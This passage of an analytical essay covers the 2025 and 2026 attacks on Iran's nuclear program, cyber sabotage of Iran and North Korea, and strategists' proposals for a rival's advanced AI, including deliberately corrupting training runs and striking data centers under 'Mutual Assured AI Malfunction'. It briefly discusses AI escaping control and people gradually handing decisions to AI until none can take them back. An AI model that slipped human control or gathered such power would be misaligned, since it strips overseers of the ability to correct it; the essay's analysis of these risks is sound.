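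Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that they had set the program back only a few months. The CIA then said that rebuilding the main facilities would take years, and the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years.

Part of this disagreement was about what counts as the program. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. But the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and nobody showed that the bombs had destroyed it. That October the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran no longer seemed to be enriching uranium but the 60 percent material was still in the country (AP's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025)).

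Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and 993 are uranium-238. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 988 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 60 percent, and only four more to reach 90 percent.

Iran could do this last step in a much smaller plant than the ones it lost. By common estimates of its better centrifuges' performance, a single chain of 174 could turn the 60 percent material into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month. Iran would still have to make the uranium into metal and build a working weapon. If enriched further, the whole stockpile would be enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure, and the agency and Western governments believe most of it is intact, according to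 Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

### The war of 2026

Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. The war's first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later strikes hit nuclear facilities. Trump said he needed to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although he still maintained that he had destroyed its nuclear program the year before.

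American intelligence gave the president little support. In written testimony that March, Gabbard said that Iran had not tried since June to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). In the statement she read aloud, she said that before the war Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. Both could be true if Iran was clearing rubble but not replacing centrifuges, though the spoken version helped the president's case much more. Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that when senators asked whether the threat had been imminent, she replied that this was for the president to decide.

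As the term was used in 2017, this was a preventive war, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and nobody produced evidence that it was about to attack with one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said Iran was building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" around its nuclear program, so waiting would have made an attack more dangerous. McMaster had been in a hurry over North Korea for much the same reason.

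Iran's retaliation was far more damaging this time. Iran attacked neighboring countries as well as American forces, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Heavy fighting died down with a ceasefire in April. In June the two governments reached a memorandum of understanding. American officials said the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that on December 1 Qatar was still trying to restart the talks, while American ships blockaded Iran's ports and tankers were hitting mines.

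### What is left of Iran's program

Grossi told the UN Security Council on October 27 that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly, and Braut-Hegghammer had feared it would rush to build a bomb, but neither has visibly happened.

But the IAEA knows much less about Iran's nuclear program than it did before the attacks. It used to inspect Iranian facilities almost daily. Since June 2025, Iran has shut out the agency's inspectors, except for a few visits to places that were not bombed, such as the power plant at Bushehr. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on November 13 that it could not establish the location or condition of the 60 percent uranium, or of another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower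 levels. It also could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this uranium to a weapons program.

Satellites can show whether Iran is rebuilding a bombed plant, but they are much less likely to reveal a few hundred centrifuges in a tunnel. Before the 2026 war, satellites picked up regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists other places where the uranium may be, including Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has declared to the IAEA without saying exactly where it is. The diplomat Sonia Farrey (2026) complained about this on behalf of four Western governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement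 in Iran*.

Iran's intentions are even harder to judge. It denies wanting a bomb, and Grossi has said it "is not and was not" developing one, according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*. In November Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over. He suspected the agency of wanting to learn how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). A government secretly building a bomb would behave like this, but so would one that wanted to keep its only remaining bargaining chip and avoid giving its enemies a list of targets.

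Iran did not test or announce a nuclear weapon for at least 17 months after the attacks on it. How much the attacks contributed to this is uncertain, because Iran was apparently not building a weapon beforehand. It is also too early for either critics or supporters of the attacks to say they were right, since the extent of Iraq's nuclear progress was discovered only ten years after the Osirak raid.

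Maintaining the delay may also require further attacks. On November 26 Trump said he would hit Pickaxe Mountain if he resumed bombing (Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*). Three days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran had built underground because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). If each attack drives more of the program underground, the next one is likely to be harder.

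### Sabotaging North Korea by computer

A government that wants to stop a rival's nuclear program without a war can try to sabotage it. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. Nobody is known to have died as a direct result. Iran replaced the broken machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

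Reuters reported in May 2015, citing people familiar with the operation, that the United States had tried something similar against North Korea at about the same time. North Korea's centrifuges were thought to resemble Iran's because both countries had dealt with A. Q. Khan. The programmers made a related worm that would activate on computers with Korean-language settings. But American agents could not get it into the machines that ran the nuclear program, because the country was so secretive and its networks so isolated. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

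The New York Times reported in 2017 that Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program in 2014. Seven of the eight Musudan missile tests in 2016 failed. Sabotage may have contributed, but the missile may simply have been flawed. North Korea switched to a different engine and flew its first ICBM in 2017.

Under the decision rule for preventive war, sabotage can be worthwhile even if it removes only a little of the risk, because it should kill very few people. Sabotage is more dangerous against a state that already has the bomb. If, during a crisis, Kim found a worm in the computers that control his missiles, he might conclude that an attack had begun and that he had to fire before his weapons stopped working. Sabotaging centrifuges carries less of this danger than sabotaging launch systems.

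### Why was North Korea spared?

North Korea's nuclear program, unlike Iran's, was not attacked. One explanation is that only North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it also had other protection long before it had the bomb.

| Target | Nuclear weapons | Other means of retaliation | Ally that might have fought for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | None | Weak, because it was fighting Iran | None | Attack |
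| Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles that could reach Israeli cities | None likely to fight Israel | Attack |
| Iran, 2025 | None | Missiles, drones and control of the Strait of Hormuz | None | Attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Perhaps one or two | Artillery near Seoul | China | No attack |
| North Korea, 2017 | Up to 60 | Artillery near Seoul and missiles | China | No attack |

In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American spy plane and killed all 31 people aboard. Richard Nixon considered bombing an airfield in reply but decided against it. North Korea had no nuclear weapons then, so fear of them cannot explain his restraint. In 1994 it had at most one or two, and the million deaths General Luck feared would have come from a conventional war. But Clinton's restraint that year is weaker evidence, because former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and brought back the beginnings of a deal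 before Clinton had to decide whether to attack.

Iran shows that the ability to retaliate without nuclear weapons is not always enough to deter an attack. It had one of the largest missile forces in the Middle East and could disrupt the world's oil supply. But its enemies attacked when its power to hurt them was unusually low, after Israel had battered Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah in 2024. The 12-day war killed few Israelis compared with the deaths American presidents expected in Seoul in a war with North Korea.

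The best statistical evidence comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, in which Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks and serious proposals to attack between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and that the prospect of military retaliation did not seem to deter them. The study provides little evidence about what happens once the target can destroy a city, because countries have almost always attacked programs that had not yet produced a bomb.

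North Korea's nuclear weapons probably matter more to its safety now than they did in 2017. Americans seem to have overestimated then how much damage its artillery could do to Seoul, and a better-informed president might be willing to risk artillery fire but not 60 warheads.

China's protection is hard to separate from both. Its 1961 treaty with North Korea promises military help if someone attacks, though nobody knows whether China would have kept that promise in 2017. Iran had no such treaty. Russia and China have reportedly given Iran intelligence during the current war, but Trump played this down, saying that to him involvement "would mean shooting," CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported. A president could not have dismissed China's involvement so easily in a war on its border.

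The other explanation is that attacks work early in a nuclear program but fail later. Syria supports this. Iraq was also attacked early, but what followed was bad, and Iran was attacked late, with a result that is still unknown. For North Korea, an attack on the Yongbyon reactor and its used fuel in 1994 would certainly have done more good than any attack in 2017. But artillery and China already protected North Korea in 1994, and by the time the nuclear program looked dangerous enough to justify a war, nobody could rely on an attack to destroy it. So the two explanations are compatible, and Iran does not show that McMaster had a good option in 2017.

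### What Pyongyang concluded

North Korea's foreign ministry condemned the American strikes of June 2025 as a violation of Iran's sovereignty. That September Kim told his parliament that the world knew what the United States did to countries after making them disarm, and that he would never give up his weapons. His remark about disarmed countries fits Libya better than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to surrender. North Korea was already refusing to give up its weapons before the strikes, so the war on Iran cannot have created that position.

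Most outside analysts thought the attacks would harden Kim's view. Victor Cha said in June 2025 that they would confirm Kim's belief in keeping an arsenal, and that the United States lacked the military option against North Korea that Israel had against Iran. Lim Eul-chul expected Kim to speed up preparations for pre-emptive nuclear attack.

Kim has some reason to think he was right to build nuclear weapons. Iran spent four years with uranium close to weapons grade but no weapon, which gave its enemies a reason to attack without giving it the means to deter them. By August 2026, Trump had fought a war to keep Iran from getting a bomb and was planning to meet Kim, who he said had 57 bombs.

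The United States and Israel began the 2026 war by killing Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, which may worry Kim more than the loss of any Iranian nuclear plant. North Korea's 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike in response to such an attack on its own leader. If Kim now thinks such an attack is more likely, he may be quicker to use his weapons in a crisis.

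## What have strategists proposed for a rival's advanced AI?

Rice and McMaster disagreed about whether the United States could tolerate a rival's dangerous capability or had to prevent it. Strategists now disagree similarly about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China. The big American ones say they want to build such systems or superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability.

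The first country to get superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Its AI could design new weapons faster than rivals could copy them. If one of those weapons could shoot down nearly every incoming missile, the country would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. The country might also lose control of its AI, which could then harm people everywhere.

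Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that a nation about to wield superintelligence "would amount to a national security emergency for its rivals." Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. They asked their American readers to imagine that China was ahead in AI.

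Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States as of 2025. That gap could matter much more if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion." They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of research.

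Such a lead might also fade. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tries to distinguish temporary leads from those that reinforce themselves, and a frightened government would have to do the same quickly. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants debated how American security might suffer if China reached human-level AI first. They wanted Washington to be able to find out quickly whether being first would give a lasting advantage. Their beliefs about this affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

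### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and think the prospect of sabotage will discourage such bids. They call this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate.

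MAIM begins with spying. Each government watches the other's data centers, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI, and tries to learn what the other's leading scientists are working on. It tolerates most projects, such as a data center that runs a consumer chatbot, but acts when it finds one that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help.

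The government then starts with mild measures, such as secretly corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, so that the model comes out worse. If that fails, it can escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down before anyone dies, and shows it which activities its rival will not accept.

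Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking sabotage would work. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

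"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be stable because each side's projects would stay visible and vulnerable to the other. A government that expected its rival to sabotage a rush to build superintelligence would gain little by attempting one, and would have a reason to accept inspections that showed it wasn't. To keep this balance, the paper recommends that governments discuss which projects are too dangerous, build data centers away from cities, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for such a rush. The hope is that this will prevent a war for some years, until governments can verify a more lasting agreement.

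### Deterring development instead of use

Rice would have let Kim keep his missiles and retaliated only if he used or sold nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack while its rival is still building advanced AI. This threat of preventive attack is meant to deter development, and it puts MAIM closer to McMaster's position than to Rice's. But the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder might kill nobody, unlike an air campaign against North Korea.

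Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. "Prevention" is the better word, since the rival's attack need not be imminent. They would disagree, because in their view a state that pursues superintelligence to dominate everyone else may already be committing an act of war, and sabotaging its project is self-defense.

This argument is stronger than Bolton's similar one about North Korea. American retaliation can still deter Kim after he has a working missile, but nobody could deter a state once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Rice's policy of waiting and deterring use could work for AI only if a rival's progress left other countries able to retaliate.

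The comparison with Iran looks weaker now than when Hendrycks and Khoja made it in September 2025. The strikes of that June could still seem like a limited operation then, but five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

### Would governments know when to act?

Governments can deter a bid for dominance only if they can recognize one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that they could. A government can count its rival's chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Any of the many laboratories working on AI might make a sudden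 advance. Spying can also raise tensions, because a spy who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may steal the means to build it.

A government that missed a rival's bid for dominance could lose everything, so it would be tempted to treat weak evidence as an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance. Spies correctly identify 90 percent of these, but also mistake 10 percent of the harmless projects for bids. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about five of every six alarms would be false. Arnold worried that a government might attack first if it expected its rival to act on such an alarm, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

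*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI is an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In the paper's list of conditions, a "red line" is the action that would bring a response.

| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing the red line | If the line is automated AI research, a state that crosses it may gain decisive power before anyone can respond |
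| Other states can see it cross the line | Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less |
| Other states can say clearly where the line is | AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a state can advance in steps that each look too small to fight over |
| Sabotage would work | Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and an attack would probably miss some of the hardware |
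| The other states are willing to carry it out | Open attacks are dangerous for the attacker too |
| The threatened loss outweighs the possible gain | A delay is a small loss compared with the prospect of dominating the world |
| Leaders respond to gains and losses | Fear of losing the race may make them take risks they would normally refuse |

MIRI also found a circular argument in the plan for inspections. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to give governments the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a government may not know when its rival has crossed the line, so it has trouble making the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or collecting large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

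### Would the threat of sabotage be enough?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a determined state might race even if it believed a rival's threat of sabotage. It would lose its program whether it stopped or was sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Let *G* be what a state would gain from dominance, *I* what it spends on the project, and *q* the chance that sabotage stops it. If the project is all it can lose, it should race when

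(1 − *q*) × *G* > *I*

If *G* is 100 and *I* is 10, sabotage must have more than a 90 percent chance of success to deter the race. If an attacker who stops the project in time also does further damage worth 100, a 45 percent chance is enough. But that damage would have to fall on power grids, ports or military bases, and by then the two countries would probably be at war.

Secret sabotage seems unlikely to achieve a 90 percent chance of success. Stuxnet wrecked only about a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz. MIRI's essay reports that in war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but never halted it. War games are weak evidence, though, because their results depend on the designers' assumptions. Open attack would also be difficult. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*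 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even a cyberattack might be too dangerous to threaten. Wildeford and Delaney recalled that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They thought Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected this, it would not believe China's threat. Rehman and his co-authors feared that MAIM would make each side so suspicious of the other's progress that it would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

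Oscar Delaney later estimated the odds. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumed that the United States was leading and made three guesses:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI and delay it by at least six months.
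- If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM would work roughly as intended. By his numbers, the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. In some of those cases, American companies would keep working in bunkers, but others could end in war. If Delaney is right, relying on MAIM means accepting a chance of such a confrontation two-thirds as large as the chance of success.

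Delaney pointed out that whether MAIM would be good is a separate question. It depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how a future dominated by the United States compares with one it shares with China. Someone who expects a country that races to superintelligence to lose control of it may accept some risk of war to slow the race, but someone who thinks researchers will solve that problem anyway has much less reason to.

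### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. They argued that governments will spy on each other's AI and prepare to attack it whether or not anyone proposes a doctrine. If they misread a rival's progress, they may attack too early. A state with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. MAIM would at least give governments milder options to try before escalating, and a reason to discuss where the dangers are.

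The strategists also denied that a threat needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals have never said how destructive an attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. In most projections the strategists cite, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

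They replied to Rehman and his co-authors that MAIM can help even if it does not stop the race. A state that expects sabotage may choose safer research methods, or spend money on protection instead of on going faster. If it fortifies its data centers and refuses to negotiate, other governments will learn that its intentions are hostile.

They are right that having no doctrine would not make the race safe, and a government tempted to bomb a data center should try something smaller first. But their argument about the power grid relies on the absence of attacks, which is weak evidence because a rival might have left the grid alone when it had nothing to gain. Their treatment of fortification is harder to accept. A government that hears threats against its data centers has reason to protect them even if it has no plan to dominate anyone, so its rivals would learn little about its intentions from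 the fortification.

### Who would be most tempted to attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied whether the race for advanced AI might lead to preventive war. They judged such a war unlikely, but thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own AI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the US–China race into four phases: both countries are pursuing human-level AI, one is on the verge of it, one has it while the other doesn't, and both have it. MAIM treats the second phase as the most dangerous, because the rival wants to stop the leader. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the third is the most dangerous, because the leader wants to stop its rival from catching up. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when human-level AI arrives.

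The theory of preventive war suggests why the country leading in AI might be more tempted to attack than the one behind. The country behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a system that does not exist yet and whose effects it can only guess. The leader already knows what its AI can do, and may be able to use it to attack with less harm to itself. Americans who discuss MAIM mostly imagine China attacking American data centers. But if the United States stays ahead, it could be in the same position as it was with North Korea in 2017, as the stronger country tempted to strike before a rival closes the gap.

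### Riding out a rival's progress

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to live with a rival's advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Their strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

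A country with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so it doesn't need to fire on a warning that may be false. Inspired by the Cold War, Frelinger and Mueller propose making American AI harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter the new weapons that an adversary's AI makes possible. A rival would then have less to gain from sabotage or a sudden attack, and Washington would have less reason to panic about the rival's progress.

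Mazarr proposes something similar. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and to improve their intelligence on each other's progress. The United States would also keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing, and defending AI hardware, and preparing power grids and other essential services to keep running during an attack. He admits that the promises alone would do little because the two countries have so little trust in each other.

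MAIM would keep data centers vulnerable, whereas Mazarr wants to protect them. Mazarr compares a data center that can survive an attack to a missile that can survive a first strike, and thinks it should make everyone calmer. Hendrycks and Khoja think it may be the start of a rush to build superintelligence. Either view could be right about a particular data center. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation for sabotage, partly to preserve the chance of a decisive victory. China might be unable to tell the early stages of that strategy from Mazarr's.

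The choice between them depends largely on how suddenly AI makes a country more powerful. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to check an AI's discoveries, and factories would still have to build its weapons. If Mazarr is right, other countries should have time to respond, and a government that attacked a rival's data centers would be risking war to stop an advantage it could have matched. But if automated research gives the leading country a decisive strategic advantage within months, resilience will not be enough. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy should work best between these extremes, where a rival's AI is dangerous but defenses can still limit the harm.

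### Promising not to use a lead

Liam Patell and Oliver Guest proposed in 2026 that the leading country bind itself not to threaten other states' survival. Rivals attack preventively because they fear what the leader will do later. If they believed they would survive the leader's success, they would have much less reason to risk a war. Rice's policy needed a similar assurance for Kim.

A promise from a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage is hard to trust, because nobody could punish the state for breaking it once it had that advantage. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. Delaney found it hard to imagine anything the United States could say before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterward.

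As a partial solution, he suggested that the United States could build a rule into its AI systems against helping it overthrow foreign governments. The systems would also have to block any attempt to build a new AI without the rule. This would be stronger than a verbal promise because the AI systems, the main source of American power, would refuse to be used that way. But American officials might be unwilling to give up so much control, and Chinese officials would need some way to check that the rule was there. The rule would also not reassure a country worried that the United States will lose control of its AI.

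The country leading in AI would probably have to show restraint well before it had superintelligence. Mazarr suggests that the United States limit its use of new AI capabilities so that other countries don't conclude it means to subjugate them. If a government used each new capability to weaken its rivals, they would be unlikely to believe it would stop later.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

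After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

"Superintelligence Strategy," the paper that proposed MAIM, supports this kind of contact, as do most of MAIM's critics. An incident channel would help most on the lowest steps of the ladder, where a government has to decide whether a ruined training run was sabotage or an accident and could ask its rival before retaliating. But a rival that had caused the damage would probably deny it, so a denial would be worth little unless the government could check it another way.

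## Do the lessons of North Korea apply to advanced AI?

Most of these proposals borrow from the nuclear age, and the comparison with AI may not hold. Rice could recommend tolerating Kim's missiles because the United States could still retaliate after an attack, would know it had been attacked, and expected any attack to be Kim's decision. The case for preventive attack instead requires that the damage last and that the attacker survive retaliation, which is easier if the target has no nuclear weapons yet.

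### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

On Rice's terms, a country can tolerate a rival's advanced AI only if the rival can't use it to disarm that country. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race still can't rule the world. Without it, the winner could demand tribute or annex territory, and countries that see this coming will run great risks to protect their arsenals.

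On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might do this. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival fires.

Nuclear weapons are probably hardest to destroy at sea. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the search area is tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to pick out faint traces that people would miss. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine at once. The defender could jam the sensors, send out decoys, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater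 speakers.

James Fearon, whose theory explains why rising powers tempt their rivals to attack, doubts that AI could make anyone confident enough to do so. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no chance to test them on the real target. An AI might estimate a 99 percent chance of success, but a president could not check that estimate. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, because smugglers already get large amounts of drugs across borders and could also bring in small nuclear bombs.

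*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite, mainly on grounds of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. But most of the price of aerospace equipment pays for engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. If a country with a large AI lead could make interceptors for $100,000 each, while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, it could afford to stop them all. Pimpale thinks this might happen by the mid-2030s. The same savings could pay for radar satellites that detect submarines by their wakes and underwater drones that follow the submarines.

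An AI lead would endanger North Korea's deterrent long before it endangered China's, because North Korea has far fewer warheads. Suppose AI let an attacker destroy 95 percent of a rival's warheads on the ground and shoot down 90 percent of the rest. Each warhead would then have a 0.5 percent chance of getting through. If each warhead's fate is independent, an attacker facing 60 warheads, about what North Korea has, would have a 74 percent chance of suffering no nuclear explosion in return. Against 600, roughly what analysts estimated China had in 2025, the chance would be 5 percent. The Modern War Institute asks what would happen in a crisis if South Korea, which already plans to hit the North's missiles with conventional weapons, acquired AI that was much better at finding them.

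Pimpale's argument depends on the rival failing to keep up. Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the critical question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. A temporary advantage has some precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors and could respond, but they might not notice if the United States got much better at analyzing the data it already collects.

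AI probably won't make a large arsenal useless soon, but it can make toleration more dangerous, because a government that fears for its weapons may act before it knows whether the threat is real. Goldstein and Salib expect such governments to let more people order a launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. North Korea's 2022 law already provides for automatic launch. These measures protect a government's ability to retaliate, but they also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

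The threat of nuclear retaliation also protects only what a country would fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with much better AI might repeatedly win conflicts over such stakes without invading a nuclear-armed state.

### Would anyone recognize an attack?

A nuclear explosion over Seoul would be unmistakable, and even a distant test leaves evidence. In 1949, American and British weather planes carrying paper filters collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb, although some officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute expects that no comparable method will reveal the first superintelligence.

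Harm done with AI could also be hard to recognize. A power failure might be caused by a cyberattack or a worn-out transformer, and an epidemic might come from a weapon, a laboratory accident or an animal. Fearon thinks AI's worst effects on security will be of this kind, because it could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons or spread propaganda that destroys trust. Some of these groups would have unclear ties to a government. A threat to annihilate the country responsible does little good if nobody can identify it. As with secret nuclear sales, a modest penalty that the victim would actually impose may deter more than a threat of annihilation.

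Some of the harm might not involve an attack, or any particular day on which a rival crosses a red line. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two such cases. In one, each disruption leaves society less able to cope with the next, until society collapses. In the other, people hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, because their competitors are doing it, until nobody can take control back.

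Ambiguity is a problem for prevention too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, point out that nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow set of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies agree to make their military systems distinguishable, for example by running them on separate hardware. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, proposes that countries account for what their chips are doing, to reduce unexplained "dark compute."

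The ambiguity of AI-enabled harm is a bigger problem for toleration than for prevention. A government that plans to tolerate dangerous AI and punish its misuse has to identify both the misuse and the culprit. Prevention would also be difficult, but a government attempting it can at least count the chips.

### What if nobody decides to do harm?

Deterrence works by changing somebody's decision, so it can't stop an accident. Let *d* be the chance that a rival would deliberately use a dangerous capability if nothing deterred it, *e* the share of that risk that deterrence removes, and *a* the chance of a disaster through accident or loss of control. For small risks, the total is roughly

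risk = *d* × (1 − *e*) + *a*

Suppose *d* is 10 percent. The table gives the total risk without deterrence, with deterrence that stops nine-tenths of deliberate use, and with perfect deterrence:

| Chance of accident or loss of control (*a*) | No deterrence | *e* = 0.9 | Perfect deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10% |

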